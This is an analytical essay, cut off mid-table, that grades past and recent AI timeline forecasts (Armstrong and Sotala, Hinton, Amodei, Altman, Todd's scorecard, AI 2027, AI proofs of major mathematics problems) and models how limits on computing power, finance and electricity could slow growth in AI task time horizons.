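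About a third of the 62 predictions classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. It also rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

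The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster argued, where "expert authority" meant a prediction based on expert intuition without further reasons. They had counted five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Both accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups.

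| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but AGI researchers and AI researchers in general seem to differ. The AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years twice as often. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests why such samples lean toward early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

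The similarity to failed predictions means little, because a forecast can only count as a failure once its date has passed. A 1970 forecast that AI would arrive in 2030 could not have counted as a failure by 2012. The most reliable finding is that forecasters disagreed widely, often by 50 years.

Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews in 2011 and 2012, all conducted by Alexander Kruel. The review gives 29 others, but these counts leave only 19. The interview forecasts, more than a third of the sample, had hardly had time to be proved wrong. Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from the sample.

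Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thought he might well have with fewer than 15 hours of study. With more than 40, he would probably have sided with doubters such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1961 thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer. Muehlhauser admits that hindsight may lead him to overrate the judgment he would have shown.

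*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that long-range forecasts are hard to grade because many are too vague. Short, precise questions are easier to grade. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 such questions about AI from Metaculus, which *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions found only weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

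### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this as a failure because the United States now has more practising radiologists than before and still doesn't have enough.

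But Hinton forecast that software would read scans better than radiologists, while the website's evidence is about jobs. His advice to students also depended on hospitals trusting the software enough to hire fewer people, and on reading scans being nearly the whole job, although radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. If any of these conditions failed, the profession could keep growing. The job figures therefore show that Hinton was wrong about deployment, but not how wrong he was about the technology.

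Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car programme, said in 2015 that his 11-year-old son would turn 16 in four and a half years and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need a driving licence. By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of the programme, was offering driverless rides, but only in parts of Phoenix, and a teenager without a licence would need the cars to work everywhere. Part of the delay came from deployment, since a company has to build up fleets and win permission city by city. The technology also fell short, as LeCun said in November 2026 that there was still no car that drives itself in all conditions.

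A forecast that AI will soon automate AI research is more likely to repeat Urmson's technical error than Hinton's mistake about jobs. Slow adoption hardly affects AI companies' own research, but their models still have to handle rare, difficult cases like those that limited driverless cars to Phoenix.

### How much past failures should count

Skeptical predictions about technology have also failed, though people collect them less eagerly than failed optimistic ones. A leading AI textbook of 1983 spent only two sentences on learning programs that start from a random network, dismissing them on the grounds that none had succeeded. Today's language models also start from random numbers. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini note that it has reached around 92% in the United States. The journalist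 Dylan Matthews thought that acquaintances who devoted their careers to AI were making a bad bet, and now admits the mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

Experts have erred in both directions, even within one survey. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but AI had not done so when the magazine checked.

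One crude way to turn the long wait into a number is Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't happened in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next k attempts is

k / (n + k + 1)

Counting each year since 1956 as an attempt gives n = 70, so the chance of AGI in the next three years is 3/74, or about 4%. But this counts 1965 and 2026 as equally serious attempts. If we count computing power instead, and companies use as much in the next three years as everyone has used on AI so far, then k equals n and the chance is close to 50%. The difference between these figures shows how much the argument from past failure depends on what counts as an attempt, though neither figure is a sensible forecast.

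Early researchers badly underestimated the hardware they needed. In 1961 Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. If Amodei is right that computing power matters more than clever techniques, Simon and Minsky could not have succeeded, and their failure is weak evidence about what far more powerful machines can do.

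Forecasters now also have years of measurements to extrapolate, while Simon and Newell had a few demonstrations, including a program that proved theorems and one that designed small electric motors. AI revenue has grown as well. Anthropic alone had $9–10 billion in 2025, perhaps as much as the entire AI industry had in 1988, before adjusting for inflation.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power and expected humanlike machines by around 2010. The hardware kept improving as he predicted, but machines didn't become humanlike by then. Today's trend models could fail in the same way, because they depend on a guess about which point on a curve corresponds to AI that can replace human researchers.

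Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it depends on hard work and money, but hardly at all when it needs a new insight. Under the scaling argument, AGI is mainly a matter of work and money. Hassabis still thought in December 2025 that AGI would take one or two major breakthroughs. If so, its date is much less certain than it appears from the smooth curves. But in 2012, Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. AI may now be able to supply some of the missing insights itself, which Simon's and Minsky's programs never could.

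## How predictions made since 2023 have turned out

Unlike Simon and Minsky, forecasters since 2023 have been able to use the systems whose progress they were predicting. Enough of their deadlines fell in 2025 and 2026 for us to compare their forecasts with what happened. Company leaders expected AI to work like an employee and rival human intelligence sooner than it did, while researchers and forecasting panels badly underestimated its progress in mathematics and the revenue it would generate.

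### Four predictions by company leaders

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for the industry; true at Anthropic by February 2026 |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, except in programming |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
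| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant. If he meant code in general, he was wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a running scorecard of prominent predictions, reaches the same verdict. Even Karpathy, an early enthusiast for coding with AI, was writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025.

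Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many people using its models. On that narrower reading, he was right about the amount of code but not necessarily about the date. He didn't say when Anthropic had passed 90%, and he remembered making the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven.

Amodei also complained that people had taken his prediction about AI's share of code to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers. Patel objected that compilers, which translate code for the machine, already write all the lines in one sense, so the share of lines is a poor measure of productivity. Amodei agreed. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine times as much, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced no human work.

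Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too. OpenAI released its general-purpose ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) points out that it struggled to attract users. Agents did better in programming, where Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Altman's "might" makes the forecast hard to refute, but he was talking about companies, not just software teams, and most companies' output hadn't visibly changed by the end of the year.

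His forecast of a research intern did better. Engadget reported that OpenAI announced on time that it had built one, and defined it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Usage figures support the claim that agents had become a real part of the research staff's work. In June the agents worked fewer total hours than the humans, but by mid-August they worked about three times as many, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The heaviest tenth of users consumed more than $7,000 worth of AI a day. Agents had also taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do.

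However, OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. Naam estimated that AI inside OpenAI reached an 80% success rate only on real tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes. A system can therefore finish some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take an hour. The agents often needed human help with longer tasks and did best on tasks with clear criteria for success, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. Human interns need help too, so the forecast should count as correct. It would have failed under a stricter test, such as completing 80% of two-day tasks without help.

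Musk's prediction failed on any reasonable reading. At the end of 2025, no model that METR had measured could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Musk's August 2026 forecast, which covers only digital tasks, sets the date two years later.

AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts and counts one as a hit. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so by solving five of the six problems. The one-in-five success rate is less damning than it sounds, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and grades one of the four misses, Hinton's on radiologists, by the number of jobs. Amodei's prediction, another miss, would count as a hit if read narrowly, which would double the success rate.

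### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

People who answered precise questions on forecasting panels mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared about 18 months of forecasts with the results (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little.

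| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
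| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd was more optimistic than most and still far too low. The FrontierMath error is easier to judge in odds than in percentages. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the odds of a correct answer are

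p / (1 − p) = e^(a(C − D))

so each extra point of capability C multiplies the odds by the same factor. A score of 40% means odds of 0.67 and a score of 94% means odds of 15.7. The odds therefore doubled about four and a half times in nine months, or once every two months. Todd's forecast, from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% four years later, implied a doubling about every eight months. Progress was about four times as fast.

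Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also read benchmark scores too literally. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, although the first step looks trivial on a chart.

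The first of these reasons makes the scorecard less impressive than it looks. Mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when models improve, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been too low on every row of the table. It is fairer to count this as one large error than as five separate ones.

Todd also has an interest in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. Finding that progress has been faster than forecast vindicates him. He does report unflattering results. Two of his five formal panel forecasts fell outside the ranges he had given, and his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But he chose which forecasts to discuss, and some that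 he left out would have weakened his case. In a 2025 forecasting survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%.

Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it can be expected to take six to 18. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code fits the rule if we count only companies like Anthropic, where it took at most 11 months. The AI research intern that Altman forecast arrived on schedule. But Todd fitted the rule to forecasts whose results were already known, and nobody has yet tested it on new ones.

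### Mathematics, 28 years early

The largest underestimate concerned open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved a major open problem 21 months after the survey.

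On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

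Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result.

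*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved in the previous few months. Mathematicians were surprised too. In October, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a result Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

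People deserve some of the credit. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and that another mathematician announced it within hours of Alpöge's. Mathematicians are still working through Masullo's draft. The Riemann hypothesis may therefore have been within reach of a determined human without AI, but that can't explain the dozens of other open problems solved in the same few months.

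A respondent could give a median of 2054 and still allow a 5% chance within two years, so that median doesn't mean the researchers ruled out 2026. Todd, who follows AI for a living, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

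The survey had other weaknesses as a guide to 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, twelve years before their date for AI solving a major mathematical problem. It is hard to see why machines that outdid every mathematician would need another twelve years, though the dates don't strictly contradict each other, since humans hadn't solved those problems either. The LEAP panel's experts came much closer, giving AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

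Researchers have been better at predicting when AI would manage small, concrete tasks in the near future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing site from scratch, write a song that people couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5 by late 2025, so AI could probably build such a site by then, about two years early. An error of that size is ordinary, but the 28-year error suggests that the respondents misjudged how mathematical ability would develop.

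### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because its authors filled it with figures and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo converted the results into a pace multiplier. At 1x, reality is keeping up with the scenario, and at 0.5x it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace = months the scenario took ÷ months reality took

The scenario was published in April 2025 and had leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as in the scenario.

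OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, exceeding the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although the scenario's authors thought that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

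The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is checked. The originally published graph contained an error, and actual progress was 0.66x as fast as its curve predicted. Progress was 1.04x as fast as in a central run of the model that the graph was supposed to show. It is fair to hold forecasters to what they published, but the second comparison is a better test of whether the model works.

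In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged within categories first so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, though critics had treated it as one of the wildest.

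Applying the multiplier also changes the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

This arithmetic assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted for this and got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for a 65% pace instead.

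In February, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, mainly because its authors had decided that their starting estimate for early 2025 was too high. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of schedule. This measure matters most for whether the rest of the scenario comes true, but it also has the weakest public evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted their most important data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of the conclusions, said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, Mother Jones reported. If the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, the five-month lead would shrink or disappear.

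The scenario did worse on politics. In it, the Chinese government starts to nationalise the country's AI research by the middle of 2026, but China's AI companies still operate as competitors. Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey overestimated AI's prominence in public opinion, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Amodei told Patel that his biggest surprise of the past three years was how few people recognised what was coming. Governments are less likely to slow AI progress through restrictions if voters are thinking about something else.

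### Why mathematics came early and jobs came late

Forecasts of when AI would become a general worker have mostly been too early. Agents didn't join the workforce in 2025 outside programming, no AI was smarter than every human by the end of that year, and Todd still finds no large effect on employment or GDP. Progress in test scores, mathematical proofs and revenue has mostly come sooner than forecast.

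Part of the explanation is that developers can train models directly on proofs and contest programs, which a computer can check, but not on most office work. The resulting gap can be large. By Naam's figures, estimates based on benchmarks put AI's 80% time horizon at 33 times the length of the real tasks it could do inside OpenAI, and 41 times at Google. Multiplying his 16 minutes by 33 gives almost nine hours. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 therefore looks right or a little low for benchmarks, but far too high for reliable office work.

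Understanding AI suggests that AI could end up solving the hardest problems in mathematics but struggling to plan a wedding. If so, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence about when AI will replace a manager. It may be better evidence about AI research, since some of the work of improving models resembles mathematical optimisation.

Revenue doesn't fit neatly into this account, because customers pay for practical help rather than proofs. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. But a tool can earn a great deal by making a small share of work much faster. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the panels had expected but much less than a chief executive's promise of digital colleagues would suggest.

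That also makes Todd's ranking of forecasters hard to interpret. The leaders mostly made predictions about jobs, autonomy and human-level intelligence, while the panels answered questions about test scores and sales. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the forecasters and how much from the questions. Schmidt was right in his prediction about mathematics, and the researchers weren't. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same questions, but company leaders rarely answer questions that can be scored.

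### From 18 months to five years

No five-year forecast made since 2023 will come due before 2028, so such forecasts can only be judged for now by extrapolating from shorter ones. Todd's rule, that six months means six to 18 when leaders say it, can be extrapolated in two ways. If the rule is right, forecasts may run up to a year late whatever their length, or events may take up to three times as long as predicted. In February 2026, Amodei forecast powerful AI in one to three years. The latest date for that would be early 2030 if forecasts run up to a year late, and early 2035 if events take up to three times as long.

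The grading of *AI 2027* suggests something in between. At 65–90% of the predicted pace, three years of progress would take about 3.3 to 4.6 years, which would put the late end of Amodei's range between mid-2029 and autumn 2030. But that estimate of the pace is based mostly on measures such as revenue, computing power and software tests. Powerful AI also requires the ability to do long, independent work, which has tended to arrive later than forecast.

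Anyone who had expected AI to stall should still revise their view in light of the recent record, but how far depends on how many separate surprises there were. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is evenly split between a fast view, on which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and a slow view, on which it has a 10% chance. Their overall estimate is 30%. If results as good as those since early 2025 were twice as likely on the fast view, the odds in its favour become two to one, and the estimate rises to 37%. Treating the five rows of Todd's table as independent evidence, each with the same two-to-one weight, would make the odds 32 to one and raise the estimate to 49%. It is easy to count one surprise five times in this way, and in this example the mistake adds 12 points.

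All these results also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power. A forecaster who was right about 2026 because that trend held could still be wrong about 2030 if companies run short of the money or chips to continue it.

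## What slower growth in computing power would do

OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is roughly fourfold growth a year. The trends that forecasters extrapolate come from a period of growth like this, which can't continue indefinitely.

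### Why forecasters watch computing power

AI companies need chips both to train models and to test ideas for better algorithms, and the tests use more computing power than the training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computing power OpenAI uses for research and development. A chip shortage would therefore slow growth in both parts of effective compute, which are the amount of training computation and the efficiency of the algorithms.

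Forecasters may give computing power more weight than it deserves because it is easy to measure. Chip makers publish their sales and satellites photograph data centres, but nobody can measure how many useful ideas researchers have yet to find.

### Limits that could bind before 2031

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the chip industry's output because they have taken a larger share of that output. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. A simple projection by Epoch AI assumed that the two companies' computing power would grow fourfold a year and the world's threefold, which would raise their share from 20% to about 80% within five years. By October 2026, Epoch AI put growth in new capacity at only about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grows at that rate, their share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year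 (4 ÷ 2.5) and reaches 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028. After that, the two companies' computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

Speeding up the whole industry would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have used up their headroom, increasing computing power fourfold each year would require this spending to more than double annually, even as chips keep improving. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Investors would pay that only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

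Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which own most of the data centres, were on course for capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Further growth therefore depends on borrowing. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an Anthropic expansion announced when the company's revenue was under $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and the lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that protected debt. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without such protection.

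Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027 but less certain for later years. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028, which would cost nearly $700 billion at the same price. A supplier that can guarantee $30 billion may not be able to guarantee 20 times as much.

AI companies' revenue also limits how much they can spend on computing. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, well above its revenue of about $36 billion. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, against revenue of about $65 billion a year in September. A company can raise its computing budget faster than its revenue for a while by spending a larger share of its revenue on computing or by using investors' money. Once investors refuse to cover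 larger losses, the budget can grow only as fast as sales. Sales may still grow quickly. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

Money can't immediately buy more chips either. The bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory to the processor), not the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put supply at about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026. Measuring computing power in dollars overstates its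 growth while prices are rising.

Electricity forecasts differ widely. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and consumption at AI-focused sites to triple, which is growth of only about 25% a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, the IEA's projection implies that the world's AI computing power will grow only about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.33).

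Ostrovsky's extrapolation is much steeper. Power demand from data centres has been doubling every year, and on that trend American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that all American industry used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

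But gas may not be enough at a larger scale. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own gas plant must build 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs, and turbines are already scarce after orders jumped 70% in 2025. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American sites with their own gas supply. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, at most about a quarter of Ostrovsky's 100. A cheaper option is for data centres to use less power at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that cutting 0.25% of their annual consumption could free 76 gigawatts of capacity on the American grid, but pausing a large training run when demand peaks is technically difficult.

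The IEA's figure is probably too low for the next year or two, since consumption at AI-focused sites grew 50% in 2025, twice the average rate the IEA projects. The figure is more reasonable for 2029 and 2030, because companies can increase their purchases of turbines and memory only as fast as manufacturers expand their factories.

Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, but very large sites usually take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion was due to take four or five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. But construction has kept pace so far. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

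Local opposition to data centres is growing, though the IEA gives no estimate of how much capacity it has blocked. Residents complain about pollution and electricity prices. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed gas turbines nearby. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. When a town refuses a data centre, the developer usually goes elsewhere and loses some months. Opposition would slow AI as a whole only if many of the places with spare power refused at about the same time.

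In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* named power as the most likely first constraint on scaling, followed by chip manufacturing. But memory and packaging ran short before electricity did. On current evidence, memory looks like the tightest limit until about the end of 2027, followed by power and building sites. Capital also looks likely to become harder to raise towards 2030.

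### From computing power to time horizons

How much would any of this slow AI itself? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give an answer in terms of METR's time horizon. Their model starts with these quantities:

- **Y** is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- **C** is the computation used for training.
- **E** is the computation used for experiments.
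- **A** is the efficiency of algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute.

The time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is how fast A increases over time t, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Both are greater than zero.

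Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and better algorithms lower it because the easy improvements have gone. The rate settles where the two effects grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, that means

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

When experiments grow as quickly as they do now, the adjustment takes months. Algorithmic progress in this model therefore depends on growth in computing power and follows it after a delay.

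The time horizon grows with training computation and algorithmic efficiency together:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research computing, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon's growth is then proportional to g, provided γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ has stayed constant, because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the model this could happen only with a constant γ.

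The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and uses an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. If computing power quadruples every year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.89, or about 3.4, a year. It therefore doubles roughly every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend.

"Halving the growth rate" here means slowing growth from 4x a year to 2x a year, because quadrupling is two doublings. Computing power then doubles every 12 months instead of every six, and the time horizon also takes twice as long to double.

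### The test on Llama and Qwen

A simple way to check whether γ is constant is to plot the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training computation for several models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of training. If γ is constant, the points should fall on a straight line with slope γ, and another family of models with different algorithms should give a line with the same slope.

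Whitfill and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points but let the starting level differ for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels.

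The line flattened slightly at the top, where extra computation helped less, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text and the largest model had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual computation with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error with an ideal balance of model size and training data. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

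The straight line over roughly four orders of magnitude is encouraging, but Whitfill and colleagues rightly don't treat it as decisive, since many other models would also predict one. The test also covers only the direct effect of training, so it offers no evidence that fewer experiments would slow the discovery of better algorithms. That slower discovery accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

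### How long the delay would be

In April 2026 the best models could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To get from one to the other, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 3) ≈ 5.8 times

At four months per doubling, that takes about 23 months, until March 2028. If computing power had begun to grow half as fast in April 2026, each doubling would take eight months, and it would take about 46 months in total, until February 2030.

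The table shows the results of the same method for other growth rates, assuming that the slowdown starts immediately and that a four-month doubling corresponds to fourfold growth in computing power.

| Computing power grows each year by | What it corresponds to | Horizon doubles every | From 3 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
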